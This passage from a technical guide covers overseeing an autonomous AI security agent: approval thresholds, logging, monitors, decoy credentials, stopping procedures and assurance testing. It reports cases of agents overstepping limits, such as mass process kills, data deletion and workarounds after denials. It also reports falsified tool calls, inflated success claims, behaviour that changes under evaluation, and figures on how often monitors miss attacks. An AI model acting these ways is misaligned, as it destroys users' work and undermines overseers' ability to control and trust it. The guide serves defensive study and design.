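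Using the same B for the login server and a laptop is a simplification, because an intruder on the server could do far more damage. But at a 16% chance, acting at once on the server would be worthwhile only if waiting cost more than $1.05 million.

B also depends on the length of the wait. If the $20,000 represents half an hour of damage at a steady rate, a two-minute wait costs about $1,300 and the laptop's threshold rises to 27%. The agent should then ask for approval when an analyst is at a desk, and act alone when the only analyst is asleep.

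C, the cost of a wrong isolation, depends on how quickly someone reverses it. It is $500 if someone spots the mistake within the hour, but perhaps much more if a salesperson can't use their laptop for a weekend. A company that lets the agent act first therefore still needs to review the action soon afterwards.

### Where the threshold misleads

The calculation treats each alert separately, but an agent can repeat the same mistake many times, like the model that kept flagging nightly backups. If a faulty software update made all 400 office laptops look infected, the agent could judge each isolation worthwhile and shut down the office. At $500 each, the mistakes would cost $200,000, as much as isolating the login server. The total would probably be higher because colleagues could no longer cover for each other. With a limit of five isolations an hour, a person would have to decide whether to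 isolate the rest.

A single command can also affect many machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. An automated check stopped it. A company should therefore classify an action partly by how many machines it affects.

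An attacker can also exploit this calculation. The $500 figure is an average, but an attacker can choose the target and the moment. If the finance director needs her laptop to submit a bid at noon, wrongly isolating it at 11:30 could cost $150,000, which would raise the threshold to 88%. An agent that still uses $500 would isolate the laptop on weak evidence, as the attacker intends. An attacker could instead flood the SOC with false alarms. About 3,300 false flags on top of the 590 in the earlier example would lower p below even the threshold for an ordinary laptop, and a company that followed the rule would stop isolating laptops automatically.

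A model's stated confidence may also be wrong. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence that an intruder is on the login server. If such reports are right 95% of the time, isolating the server at once gains $9,000 on average. If they are right only 70% of the time, it loses $46,000. The laptop decision is much less sensitive to such errors, because if the agent reports 16% and the true probability is 5%, the true probability is still above the threshold. A SOC can replace the model's figure with the share of similar past alerts that turned out to be real, but it will have few past cases of anything as rare as an attack on the login server.

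An action can be wrong even when the alert is real. In the OpenSec simulation, models often took wrong containment actions during real attacks. The company should therefore estimate the chance that a given action on a given machine is right.

### How carefully people review requests

The calculation so far has assumed a perfect analyst. The best recent figures on real reviewers come from coding agents, which often ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

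Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default for many customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a check can always catch more harmful commands by refusing more commands overall. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes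 had less serious consequences than they would for an analyst who might take down the company's own mail server.

Other studies suggest that their behaviour was not unusual. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of requests per session. This is known as approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop judging them.

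Automation bias can affect even a rested analyst. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system didn't flag. In almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews, practitioners rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks. One SOC manager described how a team that trusts a model skips one review, then skips it "again and again", until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Some interviewees also thought that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

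An explanation from the agent may not help. One engineer in the same study pointed out that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces it. For servers, a SOC could show the analyst the evidence and withhold the agent's verdict until the analyst has decided, but this takes too long to do for every laptop.

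### What an approver needs to see

Many approval requests give people little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps a reviewer judge an agent's requests. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

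The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each group of 20 a different display. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
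| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence seems to help further, but the study is too small to be sure, and after statistical adjustment the result is also consistent with no effect. Stating the consequence made no difference for unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The reviewers were volunteers, not security analysts, and they saw far more unsafe requests than a SOC would. People may pay less attention when unsafe requests are rare.

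For the example agent, a useful request might look like this, on a night when the intruder has moved from laptop 212 to a file server:

```
Proposed:     isolate file server 7
Effect:       60 people in accounts lose their shared files
To undo:      reconnect it from the console, about 2 minutes
Evidence:     record 8841: laptop-212 logged in at 03:02
              record 8863: 4 GB copied since 03:05
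Not checked:  whether a backup was due tonight
If you wait:  about 1 GB more copied every 5 minutes
```

Ordinary software should fill in as many of these lines as possible from the logs and the company's inventory. Hossain and colleagues likewise based the stated consequence on a record of the agent's tool calls rather than on the agent's own account, which planted text could have distorted. The line about undoing the action follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that requests should show whether people can recover from a mistake. The line about what the agent hasn't checked gives the analyst a reason to look further.

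A refusal also has to cover other actions that would serve the same purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to reach a goal when someone denies them permission. If an analyst refuses to isolate a laptop because its user is giving a presentation, the agent might instead disconnect the laptop by killing the program that provides its network connection. The gateway should hold all containment actions on that laptop until the analyst allows them again.

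### Speed or review

The case for letting agents act without approval is strongest for actions that can be reversed and do little harm if mistaken. An intruder can do a lot of damage in half an hour, and tired reviewers approve most requests, so waiting for approval may add little protection. Reviewing all 590 flags in the earlier example would take almost five and a half hours, even at 33 seconds each, and by the end the analysts would probably be approving requests out of habit.

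People can give each approval request more attention when they receive fewer of them. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans and commands differ, and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, but the gap suggests that people exercise judgement when asked about something worth considering. Analysts may also know things the telemetry doesn't show, such as that a backup is scheduled for tonight or a payroll run for tomorrow.

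An automated reviewer could take over some of the remaining requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent requests and a model that decides for them, which they may have little or no control over. A SOC can keep control by having the gateway enforce its written rules and using the model only to block some calls that the rules would otherwise allow. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

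Even a poor reviewer can be worth waiting for when a mistake would be very expensive. Let f be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer approves, and assume the reviewer approves every right one. Review now prevents only (1 − f)C of the harm on average, so acting at once pays when

p > (1 − f)C / (B + (1 − f)C)

If the analyst were as careless as Anthropic's testers, f would be 0.864 and the login server's threshold would fall from 91% to 58%. That is still far above 16%, so the agent should ask for approval.

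## Noticing and stopping an agent that has gone wrong

Permissions, sandboxes and approvals reduce the harm an agent can do, but some harmful actions will still get through. The company then has to notice that the example agent has gone wrong, stop it and repair the damage. All three tasks depend on a trustworthy record of what the agent did.

### What the log should contain

Besides the request, the gateway's decision and the result, the log entry for each tool call should show who made the call and what the model had read beforehand. For the isolation of laptop 212, the entry might look like this:

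```
time:      10:06:14
identity:  laptop-security-agent, model version 3.2, case 5081,
           started by the SIEM
input:     alert 77120; records 8790-8841 from laptop-212
           (an outsider could have written parts of these)
request:   isolate_machine("laptop-212")
decision:  ALLOWED, no approval needed
result:    laptop-212 offline at 10:06:17
```

An SC Media commentary on the Hugging Face attack recommends that security teams be able to identify the agent, model, version, owner, workflow and credentials behind each event. If the agent starts isolating the wrong machines after an update, responders can use the version number to identify the update as the likely cause. A record of the model's input lets the SOC find every other case in which the model read the same planted text. OpenAI also wants logs to record each action's material effect, so that responders can tell a blocked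 attempt from one that succeeded.

Refused requests may appear only in the gateway's log. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes tests in which a gateway between coding agents and a simulated service refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent tried a blocked purge command seven times. The gateway logged the attempts, but the service did not, because the requests never reached it.

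Advice differs on how much of the model's input to keep. SANS and AWS staff recommend storing every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content. A SOC's telemetry can include employees' emails and passwords, so a full log would be worth stealing. The company could keep the complete input for a few weeks under strict access controls, and the short entries for much longer.

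The agent must not be able to write to the log, because anyone who hijacked the agent could erase the evidence. The gateway and the target systems should write the entries instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also want a person to approve any request to delete logs before it runs. That rule would have stopped the patching agent in their scenario. Records that an agent can influence are less reliable, as the falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts showed.

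A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, used one to log a series of experiments on AI attackers. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and every later one. Ghifiardi acknowledges that someone who can replace the entire log can recalculate every fingerprint. The company should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system.

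### Why a hijacked agent looks legitimate

If planted text leads the agent to isolate a healthy laptop, the log entry will look much like the one above, with the right account, a valid token and a permitted action. Ordinary detection rules flag signs such as repeated failed log-ins or a password used from an unfamiliar country, and a hijacked agent may produce none of them.

In the six agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool that an agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity, and this delays detection.

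An agent that is working properly can also look suspicious. It may run hundreds of searches in a few minutes in the middle of the night, which would be strange for an analyst. The SANS and AWS guidance warns that a coding agent's many processes can set off detection software built for human users. The company therefore needs detection methods designed for the agent's work.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alarm when the agent does something specific, such as requesting a machine outside its list, working on a closed case or receiving three refusals in a row. Rules work from the first day, and an analyst can see why one fired. The agent that tried the purge command seven times would have set off the refusal rule on its third attempt.

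AWS's *Agentic security* argues that static rules designed for human activity can't keep up with agents. This is a good objection to a rule that flags unusual working hours, but a weaker one to rules for an agent that can take only three kinds of containment action. AWS also sells the behavioural monitoring it recommends instead.

A rule catches only the calls it describes, so a general detection rate for rules would mean little. For example, rules will miss an agent that isolates a healthy laptop if the laptop is named in the case and the number of isolations is normal.

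### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline is a statistical description of what the agent usually does, for example how many searches it runs per case, which systems it contacts and in what order. Software then flags large deviations from this baseline. This can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent that starts reading the finance team's files.

The SANS and AWS guidance recommends that companies start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. The company is most exposed during this period because those agents are already running without tuned detection. It can reduce the risk by requiring approval for every containment action until the period ends. The policy gateway also works from the first day because it doesn't depend on a baseline of normal behavior.

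If an attacker has already hijacked the agent when collection starts, the baseline will include the attacker's activity as normal. A month may also be too short to capture everything the agent legitimately does. If a legitimate action is needed once a month on average, at random times, the chance that it never occurs during the 30 days is e⁻¹, or about 37%, and its first appearance afterwards could raise a false alarm. The agent's response to a large malware outbreak would probably look abnormal too, just when the SOC most needs the agent to keep working.

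AWS favours "living baselines", which adapt as the agent changes. This reduces false alarms after a model update, but an agent whose behaviour worsens gradually could shift its own baseline. The six agencies suggest also comparing the agent's current goals with an approved specification, which doesn't change when the agent's behaviour does. AWS's post gives no error rates for behavioural monitoring of agents.

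### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when used. It can catch a hijacked agent looking for more access, or an agent that hits an error and starts trying any key it can find.

Ghifiardi tested decoys on a small language model acting as an attacker. The model had to export records from a simulated service, and its instructions told it where to look for a key and where to use it. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions with each of three versions of the service:

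| What the model found | Sessions in which it exported the records | Sessions in which it lost access |
|---|---|---|
| A real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| No key | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented all the thefts. Adding the decoy let the service identify the attacker in 19 sessions and cut it off. With so few sessions, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

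The placement of decoys matters a great deal. In earlier runs, Ghifiardi put them beside a real leaked key. A somewhat larger model ignored the decoys in both runs because it already had the real key, and it reached the records in six requests.

The number of decoys matters too. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for an attacker that picks one credential at random from m real ones and k decoys, where β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy:

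P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real key, one decoy and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is about 48%. With four decoys it rises to 76%. These figures hold only if the attacker can't tell the decoys from the real key, and agents can be good at spotting traps when they know what to look for. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attack agent correctly identified honeypots, which are entire decoy systems, in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues about them and in 19% without the clues.

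The usual argument for decoys, that no legitimate task would use one, is less certain with language models. In one of Ghifiardi's later experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy it found instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends a limited, reversible response to decoy use. All these experiments used small models in a laboratory.

For a security agent, a decoy password should set off an alarm only when someone uses it, because the agent may come across it in legitimate work. If an intruder steals the decoy from laptop 212, for example, the agent will have to read about it during the investigation. Decoys also can't reveal ordinary errors of judgement, because an agent can isolate the wrong laptop without trying a new password.

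### Comparing the agent's report with system records

Suppose the agent states in its closing report on case 5081 that it isolated one laptop. The company can check this automatically against the gateway's log and the laptop management system. If these sources show two isolations, an analyst should find out why. The six agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

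The comparison catches false claims and omissions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a coding agent that claimed more success in its final message than hidden tests showed. However, the agent that tried the purge command seven times reported that a gate had blocked it, so an agent can break a rule and still report its actions accurately.

Agents can also be wrong about the damage they have caused. Vasudevan, a software engineer at AWS, recounts how a coding agent at Replit deleted production data during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent said it could not recover the data. A company should check its backups before believing such a statement, just as it should check an agent's claim that all is well.

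This method misses a bad decision that the agent reports truthfully. It also fails if both sides of the comparison come from the same source, for example if the agent's software writes both the log and the report. About 7% of OpenAI's transcripts contained falsified tool calls, which shows that such comparisons can matter, but that figure doesn't measure how many falsehoods the comparisons would catch.

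### A second model as monitor

A second model can review an agent's tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The monitor doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a dangerous call, or the tools' output, which might contain planted text.

The monitor first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it wants to block a call, it reconsiders the call with more careful reasoning. Anthropic measured both stages on harmless calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to steal data:

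| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft attempts missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

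Anthropic later improved the monitor with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. According to Anthropic, the monitor's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the monitor on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

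BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of a worse result, from a test with 128 scenarios. The scenarios involved jobs such as cleaning up files or restarting a service, some with more specific instructions than others. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the missed actions never reached the monitor, because Claude Code lets some calls through without review. The monitor missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

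The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes largely from what each test counted as dangerous. Anthropic used real cases that a person had refused or flagged, while the outside test used designed scenarios and had another Claude model label the actions, with some human checking. A SOC has little reason to expect either rate on its own network and would learn more by testing a monitor on its own agent's past cases.

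Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless calls than dangerous ones. If 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous, a monitor with Anthropic's original error rates would block about eight dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones. Stopping the whole agent after every alarm would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's system instead blocks the individual call and tells the agent to find a safer approach. It stops for a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

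A monitor without access to the tools' output can't check whether laptop 212 is infected. Showing it the telemetry would let it check the agent's reasoning, but would also expose it to text the intruder wrote. A reasonable compromise is to show it only the fields that outsiders can't write, such as the alert type and the name of the detection rule.

### How much damage happens before the agent stops

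AWS points out that an agent can complete an unintended action before a person can intervene. The number of actions depends on how fast the agent works (r), how long the SOC takes to notice the problem (d), and how long it takes to stop the agent (s):

actions completed = r × (d + s)

An agent performing 10 actions a minute will complete 150 actions if detecting the problem takes 12 minutes and stopping the agent takes another three. A cap of 20 actions an hour would limit it to 20.

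| Situation | Actions completed |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes to detect, 3 to stop | 150 |
| 6 minutes to detect, 3 to stop | 90 |
| 12 minutes to detect, immediate stop | 120 |
| 12 minutes to detect, 3 to stop, cap of 20 an hour | 20 |

The agent uses up its hourly limit of 20 actions in the first two minutes, so the cap protects the company before anyone knows there is a problem. The company still needs to detect the problem, because if the agent went unnoticed for three days, as the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test did, it could complete 1,440 actions without exceeding the cap.

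If the gateway caps an agent at 20 actions an hour but resets the count at the start of every hour, an agent that goes wrong at 9:58 can complete 20 actions before 10:00 and another 20 just afterwards. Counting the actions in the previous 60 minutes prevents this. The cap should also limit the number of machines affected instead of the number of commands.

The example policy limits isolations to five an hour and leaves searches uncapped. The agent may need more than 20 searches for one case, so a cap of 20 on every kind of tool call would make investigations nearly impossible. A separate, higher limit on searches would still be useful, because a hijacked agent could gather a lot of confidential data without changing anything.

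Automatic suspension can shorten the delay further. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without waiting for a person when it crosses a set threshold. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, a decoy system raised an alert about an attacker's log-in, and software used the alert to revoke the attacker's access. The service refused the attacker's next export request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the log-in, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The 303-millisecond figure is a single measurement and excludes the time an attacker might spend before touching a decoy. An intruder may trigger a suspension on purpose, so any suspension should alert an analyst at once.

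### The stopping sequence

Once the SOC decides to stop the agent, it should work through six steps:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials and end its sessions. The service that issues tokens must also stop giving the agent new ones.
2. Cut egress from the agent's environments, so that it can't send out data or receive further instructions.
3. Disable its tools at the gateway, including searches.
4. Halt its sub-agents and cancel the jobs it has scheduled or placed in a queue.
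5. Preserve the evidence, including the model's input, the gateway's log and a copy of the sandbox.
6. Reverse the harmful actions.

Software should carry out the first three steps together, because each can fail. For example, a system may keep accepting a revoked token for several minutes, during which the network block or the disabled tool limits what the agent can do with it. The SANS and AWS guidance similarly calls for containment on four layers at once: credentials and sessions, egress, tools, and data, with the agent's access to data restricted and logging increased.

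OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue. This works well when the SOC knows the cause, such as a fault in one connector. If an agent is isolating machines for no apparent reason, the SOC should shut off all the agent's access and restore parts of it later.

Stopping only the model's process can leave its changes in place and the work it started still running. Suppose the company had let the example agent start sub-agents and schedule jobs. At 10:20, an analyst kills the program that runs the agent's loop. Three laptops stay offline, and a sub-agent carries on with its own token. The system that manages the laptops doesn't check whether the agent is still running, so at midnight it runs a job the agent scheduled earlier and quarantines the same file on all 400 laptops.

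OpenAI treats stopping the agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The incident in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods also involved queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. If Anthropic's monitor had let the deletions through, killing Claude's process might not have stopped them.

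In a SOC, the block should also remain until a person removes it. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, three agents that had lost access sent another 58 requests, some of them minutes later. The service refused every request, but its revocations expired after 15 minutes. It also kept the revocations only in memory, so restarting it would have lifted them.

The SOC should preserve evidence before reversing the agent's actions, because repairs can overwrite it. For example, restoring a machine from a backup may erase the files that misled the agent. If the sandbox normally deletes itself when a case closes, the SOC has to turn off automatic deletion first.

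### What the SOC can reverse

| Action | How to reverse it | What the company may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop | Reconnect it | Working time |
| Quarantining a file | Restore the stored copy | The file, if the copy has expired |
| Killing a process | Start the program again | Unsaved work and evidence in memory |
| Closing an alert | Reopen it | The time an intruder gained |
| Deleting logs | Restore a backup | All the records, if there is no backup |
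| Sending data outside | Not possible | Confidentiality |

Backups help only if the agent couldn't have deleted them too. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends keeping unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Backups can't undo a data leak, but if the leaked data included passwords, the company can change them.

The SOC shouldn't automatically reverse everything the agent did. Suppose the agent had isolated 20 laptops before the SOC stopped it, and 16% of its decisions were correct, as in the earlier example with rare attacks. About three of the laptops would be infected, and reconnecting all 20 would let the intruder back onto the network. An analyst should check each laptop before reconnecting it, starting with those whose users need them most urgently.

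The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that a company can return to one that behaved well. This helps if an update caused the problem, but an older version may be just as vulnerable to planted text.

### Working without the agent

Alerts keep arriving while the agent is off. If the company gets 1,000 a week and an analyst needs 10 minutes for each, turning the agent off adds about 24 hours of work a day. That would take three analysts an eight-hour shift each, and many SOCs won't have three people to spare.

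The SOC therefore has to decide in advance which alerts people will handle first. It might start with alerts about servers and administrators' accounts, then move to alerts from rules that rarely raise false alarms. Playbooks can take over the simplest responses, such as quarantining known malware. Analysts will also need to practise isolating machines without the gateway so that they can do it quickly.

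The six agencies recommend designing agents to keep some of their functions when others fail. For example, the SOC could switch off the agent's containment actions and let it continue summarising alerts. That makes sense if the fault was in the isolation tool. If planted text misled the model, its summaries may be wrong too, and analysts should go back to the original records.

OpenAI advises companies to document who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent can resume. It also recommends drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill for the example agent could place a harmless planted instruction in a test laptop's logs during a night shift and measure how long the SOC takes to notice and stop the agent. Analysts could then work for an hour without it, which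 would show whether they still have the passwords, staff and skills to do so.

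## What evidence justifies trusting a security agent

Drills are part of the evidence a company needs before it gives the example agent more freedom. Assurance is the combination of such evidence and the argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. A demonstration in which the agent catches an intruder is weak evidence on its own, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had been wrong.

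### Four claims and their tests

The argument should support a specific permission, for example that version 3.2 of the agent may isolate office laptops without approval. It needs evidence for four claims:

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the task well | Replay past incidents with known answers | It misses more real attacks than the analysts did |
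| Its limits hold when it does not | Send forbidden tool calls on purpose | Any forbidden call takes effect |
| People notice failures in time | Stage harmless failures without warning and time the response | The alarm comes after the damage the company is willing to accept |
| The company can undo the damage | Take each permitted action on a spare machine, then reverse it | Something stays lost or broken |

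Benchmark scores measure only how well an agent does its task. In his SC Media commentary, Ziv Karliner says that before expanding an agent's autonomy, a company should have proof that the agent stays within its permissions under realistic attack, that the controls detect and stop attempted violations, and that staff can shut the agent down and revoke its credentials.

Separate claims can also support each other. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 actions, and its limits fail to stop one in 100 of those mistakes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, one action in 100,000 does serious harm.

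The claims that justify trusting a security agent often aren't independent. For example, a reassigned network address in the case record would mislead both the agent and the gateway. Similarly, if the gateway enforces the limits and also writes the only log, one fault could let a bad call through and hide it. The company should therefore look for anything that two claims both depend on.

### Testing the limits with the agent assumed hostile

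A well-behaved agent rarely tests its own limits. The company can test them faster by replacing the model with a short program that sends the worst calls anyone can think of. While case 5081 is open on laptop 212, the program could:

- request all three containment actions on each of the 1,000 machines, of which the gateway should allow three requests and refuse 2,997;
- send several valid isolation requests at the same instant when the agent has one left in its hourly limit, in case the gateway counts too slowly;
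- reuse the case's token after the case has closed;
- bypass the gateway and contact the laptop management system directly;
- try to reach the internet and the gateway's log from inside the sandbox.

The program should run against a copy of the management system that records requests without carrying them out. Otherwise, a failed test could take the mail server offline.

The test of all 1,000 machines needs no statistics because it covers every combination of action and machine for that case. The gateway's rules are ordinary software and give the same answer to the same request, whereas a model may respond differently to the same alert. Still, the program only tries attacks its developers thought of, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws nobody knew about.

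People and AI systems should test a security agent's limits by attacking them, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends. The three US agencies advise organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to use AI systems as attackers only where an action beyond the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that regular tests should cover an agent's ability to get past monitors and human approval as well as technical barriers.

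Testers should also put the real agent in difficult situations. Karliner suggests testing how it responds when it cannot continue its task, when a tool fails, and when untrusted content contains instructions meant to redirect it. For the example agent, testers could delete the logs it needs and see whether it reports that they are missing or starts looking for other ways to gain access.

It is harder to show that a permitted action is harmless. The gateway can guarantee that the agent isolates only laptop 212, but not that nobody's work depends on that laptop. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the UK's NCSC says more research is needed on how to prove conclusively that "low risk" actions carry little risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. It could then close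 an unused route without fear of cutting anyone off.

### What a clean record proves

Testing the agent's judgement does require statistics. Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

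p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company needs about 3,000 error-free runs to bound the error rate at one in 1,000.

That sounds like a lot of testing, but a busy agent soon uses up the margin. If the example agent takes 200 actions a day, most of them closing alerts, the bounds permit this much harm:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the error rate | Harmful actions the bound permits |
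|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 50 days |
| 219,000 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the clean record can't show this. A company that wants to bound failures at one per year needs about three years' worth of work without a failure. It will reach that bound much sooner if it adds limits that independently stop most errors.

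The company also has to define what counts as a failure before the test starts. It may decide not to count cases where the agent needlessly isolates an ordinary laptop. It should count every case where the agent closes an alert about a real attack, but a test includes few chances to make that mistake. If 1% of alerts are real, 3,000 alerts include only 30 attacks. An agent that recognises all 30 could still miss up to about one attack in ten.

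If the agent makes one error in n runs, the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 runs to support the same limit of one in 1,000. It shouldn't fix the error and continue the same count, because the fix creates a different agent. A failed test doesn't prove that the agent is bad, since even an agent with a true error rate of one in 10,000 would make at least one error in 3,000 runs about a quarter of the time.

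### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but an attacker chooses cases that the agent gets wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 planted texts fools the agent every time. A test with 3,000 random texts would have a 74% chance of including none of them. An attacker with access to the same model could try 30,000 texts in private and would have a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker could then reuse it in every intrusion, so the agent would fail in nearly every attack.

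A better test is to have skilled people attack the agent with plenty of time, full knowledge of the defences and permission to adapt. If they fail, the company learns how much effort an attack requires, but it still can't express its risk as a percentage. Limits that hold whatever the model reads are more valuable than a longer clean record.

A model update also undermines the calculation, because the earlier runs tested the old model. If the vendor updates the model every week, an agent taking 200 actions a day completes only 1,400 runs per version. Even if the agent makes no errors that week, the upper bound on its error rate is still one in 467. Karliner advises repeating the relevant tests after any significant change to models, tools, integrations or permissions. The company could keep a fixed version in service while it tests the new one on thousands of stored cases, provided the vendor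 tells it when the model changes.

Finally, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and even when no evaluation is under way. If the agent can tell 2,700 of the 3,000 test cases from live work, only the other 300 are good evidence of how it behaves in live work, and the bound rises to one in 100.

Testers can make it harder for an agent to distinguish tests from live work by mixing test alerts into the normal queue at unpredictable times. The agencies suggest varying the timing of evaluations and whether other agents are present. The company should also compare the agent's decisions in tests with those on similar live alerts. It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake live work for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it concluded that the real internet was a simulation.

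### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A clean record can be misleading, even for ordinary security software. Part of CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update to the data that defines what behaviour the software looks for. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The failure disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world, though no attacker was involved.

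CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, traced the crash to a mismatch between the update format, which allowed for 21 values, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted anything in the last position, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed. CrowdStrike's automated checker had passed the file because it was also written for 21 values.

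The earlier successes therefore provided no evidence about the case that failed, and more updates of the same kind would not have tested the fault either.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to restart them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. A test on a healthy machine would not reveal this problem, so the example company should also practise recovering laptops that no longer start or connect.

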